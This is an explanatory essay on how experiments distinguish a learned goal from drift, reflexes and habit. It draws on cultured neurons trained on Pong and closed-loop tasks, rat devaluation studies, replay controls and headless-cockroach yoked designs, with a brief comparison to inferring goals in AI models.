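# How to Tell Whether a System Has Learned a Goal: Evidence from Neuron Cultures and AI

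## What a learned goal is, and what can be mistaken for one

A learned goal is an outcome that a system has come, through experience, to act for. A rat that presses a lever in order to get food has one. Improvement at a task is the usual evidence for a learned goal, but performance can also improve for reasons unrelated to any goal. Psychologists who study animals spent decades working out how to tell the difference. Neuroscientists faced the same problem around 2001, when they began training networks of living neurons in dishes. AI researchers face it when they infer a model's aims from its behaviour.

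Take one of the dish experiments. Researchers at the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and several universities wired cultures of mouse and human neurons to a simulation of the video game Pong, so that the cells' electrical activity moved the paddle. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, reported longer rallies in minutes 6 to 20 of a session than in the first five minutes. Ten minutes in, then, the paddle was meeting the ball more often than at the start. Several things could produce that:

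- Drift. The activity of the cells wanders over time, and it happened to wander towards better play.
- A general effect of stimulation. Electrical pulses made the whole network more active, and a busier paddle meets more balls.
- A fixed reflex. The wiring already carried signals from the stimulated cells to the paddle cells in a way that suited the game, and the effect came through more clearly once the culture settled down.
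- A learned habit. Feedback strengthened whatever responses came before hits, and those responses now run off automatically.
- Pursuit of an outcome. Hitting the ball brings about something that the network's activity is organised to obtain, and the activity would change if hitting stopped bringing it about.

The score is the same in every case, so the work has to come from the design of the experiment.

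### Neurons in a dish, and learning from reward

To make a dissociated culture, researchers separate a piece of brain into single cells, which destroys the original wiring, and spread the cells on a coated surface. *Neural Circuits on a Chip* describes how the neurons then grow new fibres and form new synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. The experiments in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* began with about 400,000 rat neurons per culture.

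The cells sit on an electrode array, a chip that both stimulates the neurons and records their firing. In *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an older design with 60 electrodes spaced 200 micrometres apart and a newer one with 26,400 electrodes spaced 17.5 micrometres apart. They also warn that such cultures lack a brain's architecture and the structured sensory input that a living brain receives. A culture has no eyes or paddle, so the experimenter decides which electrodes signal the ball's position and which cells' firing counts as a movement.

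If a culture learns, the most likely mechanism is synaptic plasticity, the strengthening or weakening of synapses. Researchers can produce it in a single synapse by making the receiving neuron fire just before or just after the synapse is active. *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays* (Wagenaar, Pine and Potter, 2006) sets a stricter standard for whole cultures, counting a change in activity as plasticity only if electrical stimulation induced it and it lasts roughly an hour or more. This excludes changes that arise spontaneously or through development.

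Reinforcement learning is a way of training software and also a theory of how animals learn. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn situations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. The procedure does not require the finished policy to contain an aim of getting reward, because training can also produce a thermostat-like rule that earned a lot of reward.

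### Two criteria for goal-directed action

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that to show that an animal acts for a goal, we need evidence that the action comes from a belief that it causes some outcome, together with a desire for that outcome. In the working version that Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) give in *Hierarchical Action Control*, a goal-directed action changes both when its causal relationship to its consequences changes and when the value of those consequences changes. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* specifies that the outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice, so a history of reward is not enough.

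An action has to meet both criteria because some behaviour meets only one. In a Pavlovian reflex, a signal for food comes to trigger a response, as when a dog salivates at a bell. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that such reflexes often weaken when the food loses its value. But they persist whether or not the response benefits the animal.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, illustrate this with a pigeon. A small visual stimulus had reliably predicted food, and the bird repeatedly pecked at it. The experimenters then made any peck cancel the food. The pecking died away because the stimulus no longer predicted food. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson note that such cycles can go on indefinitely. A bird that pecked in order to get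 food would have kept holding back, since holding back had brought food. Under the original arrangement, though, the pigeon's pecking would have looked exactly like working for food.

Heyes and Dickinson argue that because evolution fits animals to their normal surroundings, behaviour with no belief or desire behind it will look rational there. The only way to tell whether an animal is acting on beliefs and desires, they say, is to look at situations where its actions have different consequences from the usual ones. The same reasoning applies to any system fitted to its circumstances by training instead of evolution.

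Experimenters call the dependence of outcomes on actions contingency, and a simple measure of it is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes a human version of the experiment, in which people could press a key as often as they liked. Each second had one probability of a money reward if they pressed and another if they didn't. If those probabilities are 60% and zero, the difference between them, ΔP, is 0.6, and pressing raises the chance of a reward. If they are equal, ΔP is zero and pressing makes no difference, however much money people receive.

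Mice in *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* faced the second situation. They had learned to press a lever for food, and then food began to arrive at random, about every 80 seconds on average, whatever they did. Over eight days they pressed less and less but visited the food tray as often as before, so they still wanted the food. However, eight days is long enough for a mouse to slowly unlearn a response that no longer produced food. A fast adjustment would be better evidence that the animal knows what its action does.

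### The lever and the spoiled food

The classic test of the value criterion avoids the problem of slow relearning. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then taught half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the other half an aversion to the second food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the aversion came from illness caused by a lithium chloride injection. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

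The control rats had also acquired an aversion, so illness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. They found the same result in a second experiment, where they strictly alternated the two foods within each session so that both were equally associated with the place and time of training.

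Withholding the food during the test matters just as much. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty, and any animal that learns from punishment would have slowed down. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad. If the food had only strengthened a tendency to press, both groups would have pressed the same amount.

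Rats sometimes press as much for a devalued food as for one they still want, and researchers use this to identify a habit, a response that a situation sets off regardless of the outcome. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse to eat. Long practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but the amount of practice is a poor guide to whether it has. Rats free to press throughout a session can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. In Bouton's laboratory, rats that could earn food only during 30-second tones still pressed less for devalued food after roughly 1,054. The difference depended on how predictable the food was. With the number of rewarded presses held equal, rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet but stayed goal-directed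 when only half the tones did.

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same distinction. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and nudges it after each experience. In the simplest case the update is

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α[r − Q(press)],

where r is the reward just received and α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. After enough pellets worth 1 each, Q(press) is close to 1. Illness away from the lever leaves it there, because no press has occurred and so no update has either. A model-based learner works out the value when it needs it:

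V(press) = Σ P(outcome | press) × u(outcome).

Here u is the current worth of each outcome. When the pellet's worth falls from 1 to zero, the pellet stops adding to the value of pressing, with no further practice. Many researchers therefore treat model-based control as the computational form of goal-directed action and model-free control as that of habit, though Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that experiments have settled how well the match holds.

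A system can also fail the test while having a goal. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats trained while hungry to work for sucrose solution or food pellets. Switching the rats from hunger to thirst changes their behaviour only if they have already consumed both while thirsty. An experimenter who tested rats without that experience might wrongly conclude that they had no goal. Balleine and colleagues found a similar problem when thirsty rats had to perform one action and then another, a lever press and a chain pull, to get sucrose. After the sucrose was paired with illness, the rats cut back on the second action but not on the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test cut back on the first action too. An experimenter who skipped the tasting and measured only the first action would have concluded that it was a habit. Confusion or forgetfulness can also keep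 behaviour from changing, as Balleine and Dezfouli point out, so a null result is weak evidence of habit.

### The controls

Most of the experiments on cultures use a closed loop, in which the system's output changes its later input. The controls break the loop, alter it, or measure what happens without it.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Drift baseline | Measures how much behaviour changes over a comparable period without training | The change would have happened anyway |
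| Open loop | Supplies input that arrives regardless of the system's output | Stimulation of that general kind is enough |
| Replay control, or yoked control | Delivers the same input as a closed-loop session, recorded earlier or taken from another subject | The particular pattern of input is enough, whatever the system does |
| Retention test | Switches off the training feedback and checks whether the improvement lasts | The improvement was only a passing reaction to the feedback |
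| Contingency test | Changes or removes the link between action and outcome | The behaviour runs on regardless of what it brings about |
| Devaluation test | Makes the outcome worthless away from the task, then checks whether the system still works for it | The behaviour is a habit, indifferent to the outcome's present value |
| Decorrelation test | Separates two things that always occurred together in training | The behaviour tracks the companion of the supposed goal |

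The drift baseline is essential because cultures change even when left alone. Wagenaar and colleagues compared the hour after stimulation with the hour before it. To measure drift, they also compared the two hours before stimulation with each other. Training has to produce a bigger shift than this drift. They warn that drift in these cultures is typically much larger than the variation from one trial to the next, so a statistical test that accounts only for trial-to-trial variation can find a highly significant effect of training where there is none.

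Replay controls also have a weakness, because a recorded signal may reach a culture in a different state from the one that produced it. It is easy to read too much into retention or its absence. Habits last, so a lasting change need not involve a goal. A rat that stops pressing a lever soon after the food stops may still have food as its goal, since pressing no longer produces any.

### Change, feedback and pursuit

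Reports of learning often fail to distinguish three claims: that the system changed, that the change depended on feedback, and that the system pursues the outcome. A comparison with baseline drift can support the first claim, but it doesn't show whether the system's own actions contributed to the change, since a fixed schedule of pulses could also alter a culture.

Researchers can test whether a change depends on feedback by comparing a closed loop with an open loop or a replay. Yaron and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment of this kind, in which stimulation that responded to a culture's activity produced more lasting changes in its connections than random stimulation did. But dependence on feedback doesn't show that a system has learned a goal, because feedback can also build a habit or reshape a network without giving it any outcome to pursue.

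Evidence of pursuit comes from contingency and devaluation tests, while decorrelation tests establish which outcome the system is pursuing. Suppose a rat always finds food under a lamp at the left end of a maze. It may reliably turn left because it is looking for food, because it is attracted to the lamp, or because it prefers turning left. Moving the lamp and the food to different places starts to separate these explanations.

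In the Pong work, Kagan and colleagues compared live feedback with sessions in which a miss had no consequence. That comparison helps show whether feedback mattered, but their description of the cultures as organising their activity "in a goal-directed manner" implies that the cultures were pursuing an outcome. To test this by devaluation, an experimenter would have to make the signal that follows a hit worthless to the culture, away from the game, and confirm independently that this had worked. Confirming this is easy with rats, because they leave the devalued food uneaten. With a culture, the experimenter has to infer the outcome's value from a theory. Kagan and colleagues used the theory that neurons act to avoid unpredictable input.

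## Training one response in rat neurons, and the problem of drift

The argument over whether neurons in a dish can learn began with a much simpler task than Pong. In *Learning in networks of cortical neurons* (2001), the neuroscientists Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom reported training cultures of rat neurons so that a pulse at one electrode made cells at another electrode fire more reliably. Eytan (2011), in *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks*, called this the first demonstration of learning, and not only plasticity, in living networks outside the body. Eytan had worked with Marom, but Yaron and colleagues also count the study among the field's foundational work. Other laboratories have had mixed success in repeating the result.

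### Stimulate, stop, rest

Shahaf and Marom first looked for an electrode that responded weakly, with a spike after roughly one pulse in ten. Only spikes in a short window around 50 milliseconds after the pulse counted. That is late enough for the signal to have travelled through synapses. Each training cycle then went as follows:

1. Send a pulse through the stimulating electrode every one to three seconds.
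2. After each pulse, work out how often the chosen electrode responded to the last ten.
3. Stop when the rate reaches two in ten, or after ten minutes if it never does.
4. Leave the culture alone for five minutes, then start again.

The score is the number of pulses needed in each cycle, or the time they take. A learning curve plots this score against the cycle number, and a falling curve counts as learning. Pimashkin, Gladkov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive enhancement of learning protocol in hippocampal cultured networks*, describe two checks from the original work. The open loop produced no learning effect. In the closed loop, only the response at the chosen electrode changed.

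### The end of stimulation as a reward

A rat that presses a lever is rewarded with food, while the reward for these cultures was five minutes without pulses. Shahaf and Marom thought that was enough. Under their theory, which they called the stimulus regulation principle, learning needs no separate reward signal. In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, Joost le Feber, Jan Stegenga and Wim Rutten describe the reward as a reduction in the stimulus that was driving the change, which prevents new associations from forming.

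Pulses disturb the culture, and its connections keep shifting until some arrangement produces the desired response. The pulses then stop, and that arrangement stays in place. The next cycle starts from there, so the response comes sooner. *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, which develops a related theory, reduces the method to two steps: stimulate the network, and remove the stimulation when the desired behaviour appears.

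On Shahaf and Marom's own theory, a culture could improve at the task without pursuing a goal, just as a pack of cards ends up with the ace of spades on top if someone shuffles it until that card comes up and then stops. Even complete success would therefore be weak evidence of a learned goal, though it could still show that the change depended on feedback.

Unlike a pack of cards, a culture stays active during the rest period, and its cells often fire in bursts that spread across the whole network. Le Feber and colleagues point out that many of the spikes in these bursts are close enough together to alter synapses. The rest period could therefore undo what the pulses had just produced, so the principle is a hypothesis that experiments have to test.

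### Measuring drift

According to Wagenaar and colleagues, no other group had published a peer-reviewed confirmation of this result, or of several related ones, by 2006. They started with simpler effects that other researchers had reported, in which strong trains of pulses changed how often a culture burst or how it responded to test pulses. They tried about a dozen such protocols in 112 experiments on 18 cultures. They did not directly test Shahaf and Marom's closed-loop procedure, but their way of measuring drift applies to any claim that training changed a culture.

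If N is the number of bursts in an hour, and control and baseline are the first and second untreated hours before stimulation, the two quantities to compare are

change across stimulation = |N(after) − N(baseline)|

drift = |N(baseline) − N(control)|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change counts. Cultures drift in both directions, and without the bars the rises and falls would cancel out in the average.

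Suppose a culture bursts 300 times in the control hour, 380 times in the baseline hour and 465 times in the hour after stimulation. The count rose by 80 with no treatment and by 85 after stimulation, so only five bursts are left to attribute to the stimulation. A researcher who had recorded only the last two hours could mistake the whole rise of 85 for an effect of stimulation, because if bursts came at random and at a steady rate, two such hours would typically differ by only about 30.

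Only one of the 28 experiments that counted bursts showed a change across stimulation that was significantly larger than drift. In that culture the bursts became rarer, whereas earlier work had reported that they became more frequent. Wagenaar and colleagues suspect a fluke, which is consistent with a 5% false-positive rate, since 28 experiments would then produce at least one false positive about three-quarters of the time.

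A second set of experiments shows how drift can be mistaken for a specific effect of stimulation. An earlier study had reported that after a train of pulses to one electrode, responses to stimulation at a given test site tended to rise or fall together across the whole array. Wagenaar and colleagues saw the same pattern, but it was just as strong when they compared two hours with no treatment between them.

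They traced the pattern to bursts. A test pulse that set off no burst produced perhaps 10 to 100 spikes across the array, while one that did could produce over 1,000. Each site received only 20 test pulses an hour. If an ordinary response is 50 spikes and a burst is 1,000, four bursts in 20 pulses give an average of 240 spikes, and five give about 288. The extra burst raises the average by a fifth, and it does so at most recording sites at once because a burst involves nearly every cell. Wagenaar and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the earlier finding, which included a relationship between sites that they did not see themselves. In the earlier study, however, the pre-treatment recording was not split into two periods, so there was no way to check.

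One protocol, which paired pulses at two electrodes in a fixed order, did produce changes larger than drift. Responses to the leading electrode grew and responses to the following one shrank, as the known timing rules for single synapses would predict. In the original paper, the researchers attributed this success to suppressing bursts with scattered electrical pulses, and took it as support for their earlier idea that bursts interfere with plasticity.

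In *Correction*, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007) reported that they had mixed up the codes for two datasets. The successful protocol had used extra magnesium to suppress bursts, with a shorter course of paired pulses, and they withdrew the paragraph that drew the lesson about electrical suppression. With the labels corrected, none of the protocols that used electrical suppression produced a change beyond drift. It would be surprising if magnesium explained the success, because it partly blocks a receptor involved in plasticity and because several other protocols with added magnesium had no detectable effect. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test treated 167 pairs of electrodes as separate observations, although they came from eight experiments on four cultures.

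These mostly negative results don't show that cultures cannot learn. Wagenaar and colleagues suggest that constant bursting may quickly reverse any change, that the synapses may already be as strong as they can get, or that cultures lack chemical signals that a developing brain would supply.

### Repeating the closed-loop experiment

Le Feber and colleagues at the University of Twente repeated Shahaf and Marom's procedure with small changes and added the missing comparison. They attempted training 16 times. In three cultures they found no suitable electrode to train, and in three other experiments the whole network's response to the pulses faded too quickly. The ten usable experiments lasted a little over five hours on average.

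In five of the ten, the number of pulses needed fell at first, rose again around cycle 20, then settled at a low level. In three, it was low from the start, which is hard to interpret because a culture that already meets the target has nothing to improve. In the other two, it fluctuated wildly with no trend. Averaged over all ten, the number fell significantly as training went on.

The first ten cycles looked much like the original results. Shahaf and Marom had published only ten to twelve cycles, so their graphs stopped about where the Twente average often began to worsen. Le Feber and colleagues noticed a similar rise near cycle 18 in a later graph of Marom's, averaged over 16 experiments, and they think the rise is too common to be a coincidence. They think the pulses can change one connection fairly quickly, but the rest of the network then settles into a new balance that may or may not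 preserve the change. An experimenter who stopped after ten cycles would report steady learning and miss the later decline.

To measure how training changed the whole network, the team estimated the strength of the connections between electrodes. For each pair, they calculated how likely one electrode was to record a spike shortly after the other had. They did this for spontaneous activity before and after training, then calculated a plasticity index by multiplying the share of connections that changed significantly by the average size of the change. The index is 0 if no connection changed significantly and 1 if every connection changed by 100%. They also calculated it for cultures that received pulses at randomly chosen electrodes and for cultures that received no pulses.

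| Five-hour condition | Experiments | Connections that changed | Average size of change | Plasticity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop training | 10 | 65% | 55% | 0.43 |
| Random stimulation | 4 | 35% | 57% | 0.20 |
| No stimulation | 7 | 34% | 28% | 0.10 |

The index was significantly higher for training than for random stimulation or no stimulation. The latter two did not differ significantly from each other, but with only four experiments against seven, that comparison had little chance of finding a difference. So closed-loop training appears to have changed the networks more than they changed on their own, a test that nearly all of Wagenaar's protocols failed.

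Le Feber and colleagues conclude that the extra change must come from the stimulation's dependence on the culture's response, but their controls leave some room for doubt. The random pulses moved from electrode to electrode, while training used one fixed site. Fixed and random sites had similar effects in separate one-hour sessions (0.10 and 0.12), which makes the site an unlikely explanation, but training lasted far longer than those sessions. The trained cultures were also younger, averaging 26 days old, compared with 41 for those given random stimulation and 34 for those given none. Eytan says cultures pass through several stages of development in their first month, so some of the trained ones may have been changing faster regardless of training.

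### More change, in no particular direction

The plasticity index measures how much connections changed but not in which direction, so it would be just as high if every change had made the trained response less likely. The data also do not suggest an orderly shift, since some connections grew stronger, others grew weaker, and the average change in strength was not significantly different from zero. Connections changed extensively even in the two cultures whose learning curves had no trend. A high index therefore shows that training disturbed the network a good deal, but any evidence that the changes made the trained response more likely has to come from the learning curve.

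Eytan's review supports this caution. Eytan reports that stimulation changes connectivity, but that the direction and size of the changes are hard to predict and differ between protocols and laboratories. Stronger stimulation seems to produce larger changes. Eytan nonetheless treats Shahaf and Marom's result as replicated by several groups.

Eytan also knew of no culture that had learned two input-output relations at the same time, or a sequence involving more than two neurons. A culture can easily meet a single target by accident, because if it becomes more excitable, almost any electrode will respond more often. A general rise in excitability could not make a culture respond more at one electrode and less at another. Eytan suspects that the cultures are too densely interconnected for such a task, since it would be extremely difficult to change a few pathways without disturbing most of the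 others.

Pimashkin and colleagues had this problem with cells from the mouse hippocampus. They wanted to train electrodes that already responded fairly strongly, so they replaced the fixed target with one suited to each electrode. First they stimulated the culture in an open loop and recorded the response rate, averaged over ten pulses at a time. Then they set the target at a level that only the top 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the electrode's readings had reached. Training ran for 30 to 35 cycles and was much slower, with about one pulse every 17 to 20 seconds.

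Only the 15% setting produced learning, in six of its nine experiments, or six of 24 across all settings. Pimashkin and colleagues argue that an easy target fails because random fluctuations reach it too often. That may explain the failures at 20%, but not those at the more demanding 5% and 10% settings. When they retested the six successful cultures four to six hours later, three had kept the improvement.

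In the mouse cultures, the trained electrode responded more after successful training, but so did the rest of the array, and the difference between the two was not significant. Shahaf and Marom had reported a change only at the chosen electrode. A general rise in excitability would explain the mouse cultures' improvement even if they had not learned the particular response. Pimashkin and colleagues suggest instead that their higher targets required the network to reorganise more broadly, which also fits the data.

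### How a stopping rule can flatter the results

Every version of this experiment stops stimulating when the response rate reaches a target, and a fluctuating rate will reach the target from time to time by luck. Imagine a cell that responds to each pulse with a fixed probability p, independently of what came before, and never learns. The stimulation stops as soon as two responses fall within ten pulses. The average number of pulses this takes is

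(1/p) × [1 + 1/(1 − (1 − p)⁹)].

The first response and each later one take 1/p pulses on average. The fraction inside the brackets is the average number of later responses needed until one comes within nine pulses of the previous one. For p = 0.1, the total is about 26 pulses. Roughly one cycle in four would end within the first ten pulses. With a pulse every five seconds, fewer than one in a hundred would run to the ten-minute limit, so the culture would appear to reach the target in almost every cycle.

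Luck of this kind only makes a learning curve jagged, whereas drift can make it slope downwards, and the scoring magnifies the effect. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the average number of pulses drops from 74 to 26, and at 0.2 it is 11. A modest rise in excitability, unrelated to the feedback, would therefore look like a large improvement.

Selecting curves after the experiment can also create a slope. Among enough jagged curves, some will start high and end low by chance, and averaging only those will produce a smooth decline. Pimashkin and colleagues counted an experiment as successful if the average time to target in its last ten cycles, divided by the average in its first ten, was below a cutoff (0.5 in their methods section, 0.6 in their results). They then showed that the successful experiments had significantly lower ratios than the open-loop sessions. But they had chosen the successful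 experiments for their low ratios and had not filtered the open-loop sessions in the same way. A fairer test would compare all the training runs with all the open-loop runs, or count how many open-loop runs would have met the cutoff for success.

The rule can also distort a comparison of early and late responses. Le Feber and colleagues illustrate one successful experiment by plotting the responses to the first ten pulses of training against those to the last ten. If the last cycle ended because the culture had reached the target, its last ten pulses had to include at least two responses, because otherwise stimulation would have continued.

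Some of the evidence holds up against these objections. Pimashkin and colleagues applied their scoring to the open-loop recordings by working out when reaching the target would have ended each cycle, and the average curve stayed flat. This is evidence against luck or steady drift as a complete explanation. But the open-loop session always came before training, so a culture could still have begun to drift later. Le Feber and colleagues averaged all ten of their usable experiments, including the two with no trend, and still found a decline. But they had no open-loop learning curves of their own and used Shahaf and Marom's for comparison.

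A replay control would make the comparison more rigorous if the trained cultures and those given the replay were scored by the same rule. Researchers who used rat neurons to steer a simulated animal did replay recorded training.

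## A simulated animal steered by rat neurons, and the replay control

The replayed training came from Douglas Bakkum, Zenas Chao and Steve Potter at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network* (2008), they connected living rat cultures to a simulated animal and trained them to move it in a chosen direction. They let software vary the pulses, whereas Shahaf and Marom had repeated one fixed pulse. After wrong movements, the software tried different patterns and favoured those that were followed by improvement.

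### How firing became movement

The team worked out the method on a computer model, which Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008), in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, describe in detail. It had 1,000 model neurons, 50,000 synapses and 60 virtual electrodes. The simulated animal moved inside a circle with a radius of 50 units, and its task was to reach a small circle in the middle, with a radius of 5, and stay there. Every five seconds the software went through these steps:

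1. Signal which quadrant the animal is in, using three pulses at three electrodes. Each quadrant has its own sequence.
2. Count the spikes at every electrode in the 100 milliseconds after the third pulse, and find their centre of activity, which is like a centre of mass. Its offset from the middle of the array sets the animal's next step.
3. If the step leads inwards, or the animal is already in the small circle, send scattered random pulses until the next signal.
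4. If the step leads outwards, send a training pattern for five seconds. A pattern is a pair of pulses at two electrodes, separated by a fixed delay and repeated over and over.

The paired pulses alter synapses through their relative timing. Nobody could tell in advance which pair would turn the animal the right way, so the software searched a pool of 660 patterns for each quadrant, one for every combination of 60 electrodes and 11 delays. When a pattern improved the next step, the software added a copy of it to the pool. When the next step was worse, it removed a copy unless only one was left. A pattern that had gained nine copies would make up 10 of 669 entries, so the software would draw it about ten times as often as at the start.

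The search had to continue throughout training because, as *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* explains, the effect of a given pattern on the centre of activity shifts as the network changes. When Chao and colleagues tested this by allowing only the most frequently used pattern in each quadrant, the animal never recovered.

Before each run, the team scaled the movements so that every quadrant's signal already sent the simulated animal inwards. Ten minutes into the run, they swapped the signals for the north-east and south-west quadrants, and the animal began to head outwards in both. Training restored the correct behaviour in 10 of 15 set-ups, after 89 minutes on average. In some of the failures, the responses to a signal were concentrated in one part of the network, which made the direction of movement hard to reverse. In others, two signals activated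 many of the same neurons, so correcting the response to one disrupted the response to the other. When the team chose signals that avoided both problems, all ten new runs succeeded.

This task was harder than raising the response at one electrode, because the network had to reverse two responses and keep two others. The living cultures in this project only had to move the animal in one desired direction.

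Drift was a problem even in the model. In an hour with no training, the animal stayed near the centre if random pulses filled the gaps between signals, but wandered off after about ten minutes without them. Chao and colleagues measured how much the animal's direction of movement revealed about the position signal. With four quadrants the maximum is 2 bits, and over the hour without random pulses the amount fell from 1.40 bits to 0.14.

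### Playing the training back

After two hours of live training, the change in the living cultures' responses stayed above baseline for 80 minutes, which meets Wagenaar and colleagues' standard of roughly an hour. The cultures also needed fewer and fewer training patterns to move the animal correctly. Bakkum, Chao and Potter then replayed a training sequence that had worked, regardless of how the animal was moving. The replay produced no significant lasting change (p = 0.82), and the animal did not move as desired.

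The replay keeps the number, place, order and timing of the training pulses and removes only their dependence on the animal's movements. A comparison with unstimulated cultures would have been much weaker. Bakkum's doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of embodied dissociated cortical cultures*, reports that almost any stimulation could alter a culture, so a trained culture would differ from an unstimulated one even if the feedback had no effect.

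In the simulation, the team restored each network from the ten successful runs to its original state, with the same synaptic strengths and position signals. Then they played back the recorded training, including the random pulses. At the outset, only the random noise in the model neurons was different. This noise sent the animal on a different path, and soon the training patterns no longer matched its mistakes. The table gives the average success rate for ten runs of each kind.

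| Simulated condition | First 10 minutes after the swap | Last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Live training | 9.8% | 53.6% |
| Live training, long-term plasticity switched off | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Live training, one pattern per quadrant | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Replayed training | 9.2% | 11.6% |

The second row shows that the software could not solve the task without changes in the network's synapses. The synapses also changed in the replayed runs, but they ended up in a different arrangement that did not solve the task.

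The 53.6% needs some caution because it shares a weakness with the stopping rules in the earlier experiments. A run ended once the animal had spent 90% of ten minutes in the small circle, so the last ten minutes of a successful run were bound to look good. The team also replayed only successful runs. If those successes had been lucky, a second attempt with new noise would probably have failed even with live training. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because live training succeeded in all ten later runs, while replay failed in all ten of its own. If the two methods were equally good, this result would occur by chance about once in 185,000 times.

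So the improvement depended on feedback. It is less clear that the network learned how its movements affected what happened next. If someone recorded a driver's steering and replayed it the next day with the car starting a few centimetres to the left, the car would soon leave the road. The replay would fail because steering has to respond to where the car is, even though the car has learned nothing. Similarly, replay may have failed with the network because the software could no longer choose patterns to suit the network's current state.

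### Church's objection and the headless cockroach

The psychologist Russell Church identified a related problem in 1964, in *Systematic effect of random error in the yoked control design*. He argued that random differences in how strongly animals respond can put the trained group ahead of its yoked partners even if no animal learns anything.

The objection later became part of a dispute about headless insects. Horridge (1962), in *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*, argued that clusters of nerve cells in each body segment play a large part in controlling the legs, so lasting changes in posture might arise there without the brain. In the experiment, a headless cockroach hangs above a dish of salt water and gets a shock whenever its leg touches the surface. A yoked partner gets the same shocks regardless of where its own leg is. The trained insects come to hold their legs up more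 than their partners do, which looks like learning to avoid the shock.

*What does the headless cockroach remember?* (Willner, 1978) explains the flaw as an asymmetry between the two insects. The shocks stop for both when the trained insect lifts its leg, but if its leg is down, they continue even when the partner lifts its leg.

Suppose that a shock makes every insect lift its leg at once, by a reflex that never changes. In half the insects the leg stays up for ten seconds after the latest shock, and in the other half for two. The trained insect gets a new shock the moment its leg comes down, so its leg is up practically all the time. Random pairing gives four equally common combinations:

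| Trained insect's reflex | Partner's reflex | Time between shocks | Trained leg up | Partner's leg up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 100% | 20% |
| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 100% | 100% |

The trained insects average 100% and their partners 80%. The whole gap comes from the pairs in which a partner with a short reflex receives shocks timed for a long one. The opposite mismatch doesn't offset it, because extra shocks only keep the partner's leg up. Testing more insects would only make the 20-point gap more statistically significant.

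### Reversing the requirement

One way to test for a simple lifting reflex is to shock an insect whenever its leg is out of the water. If shocks simply make legs go up, the insect should do badly. Willner trained headless cockroaches on both lifting and lowering tasks. In the easier version of the lifting task, trained insects had their legs in the water for about 7 seconds a minute over the first 15 minutes, compared with about 42 for their partners. In the lowering task, trained insects kept their legs in the water 19 seconds a minute longer than their partners did. Most shocks of the kind used in the lowering task made the leg go up, so a simple lifting reflex cannot explain both results.

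When the shocks lasted ten times as long, the lowering task worked better, and the gap between trained insects and their partners grew to 30 seconds per minute. Willner remained cautious because these longer shocks pulled the leg down by themselves. Some of what looked like learning to lower the leg may have been a direct effect of the current.

The retention tests were also misleading at first. Insects that had learned to lift took fewer shocks when Willner retrained them up to half an hour later, but their legs had not yet sunk back to the starting height, which made the task easier. This difference in leg position was enough to explain the improvement without memory. The lowering task did not have this problem, and there the insects did no better when Willner retrained them after 15 minutes.

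Willner then reversed the requirement for the same insects. After a 15-minute break, they learned the opposite response about as well as fresh insects did. Without a break, insects that had learned to lower the leg received an average of 128 shocks while learning to lift it, compared with 68 for those that had rested. The simplest explanation, Willner suggests, is that they remembered the first response but forgot it within 15 minutes.

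When Willner later gave the yoked insects control over the shocks, they did worse than fresh insects at both tasks, and on the lifting task the handicap lasted up to an hour. The shocks they could not control had evidently affected them, so the gap between a trained group and a yoked group may partly reflect harm to the yoked animals. Comparing both groups with one that receives no shocks makes it possible to tell.

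Bakkum, Chao and Potter replayed the training to the same network of rat neurons that had received it live, so differences between subjects cannot explain their result, but changes in the network's state over time could. Suppose a pattern moves the network one unit towards the target in one state and one unit away in another, and the two states are equally common. If live selection delivers the pattern in the favourable state 80% of the time, the average gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units per use. If a replay delivers it without regard to the state, the average gain is zero. The network did change in a useful direction, and the change depended on feedback, but the software, not the network, kept track of which patterns improved the movements.

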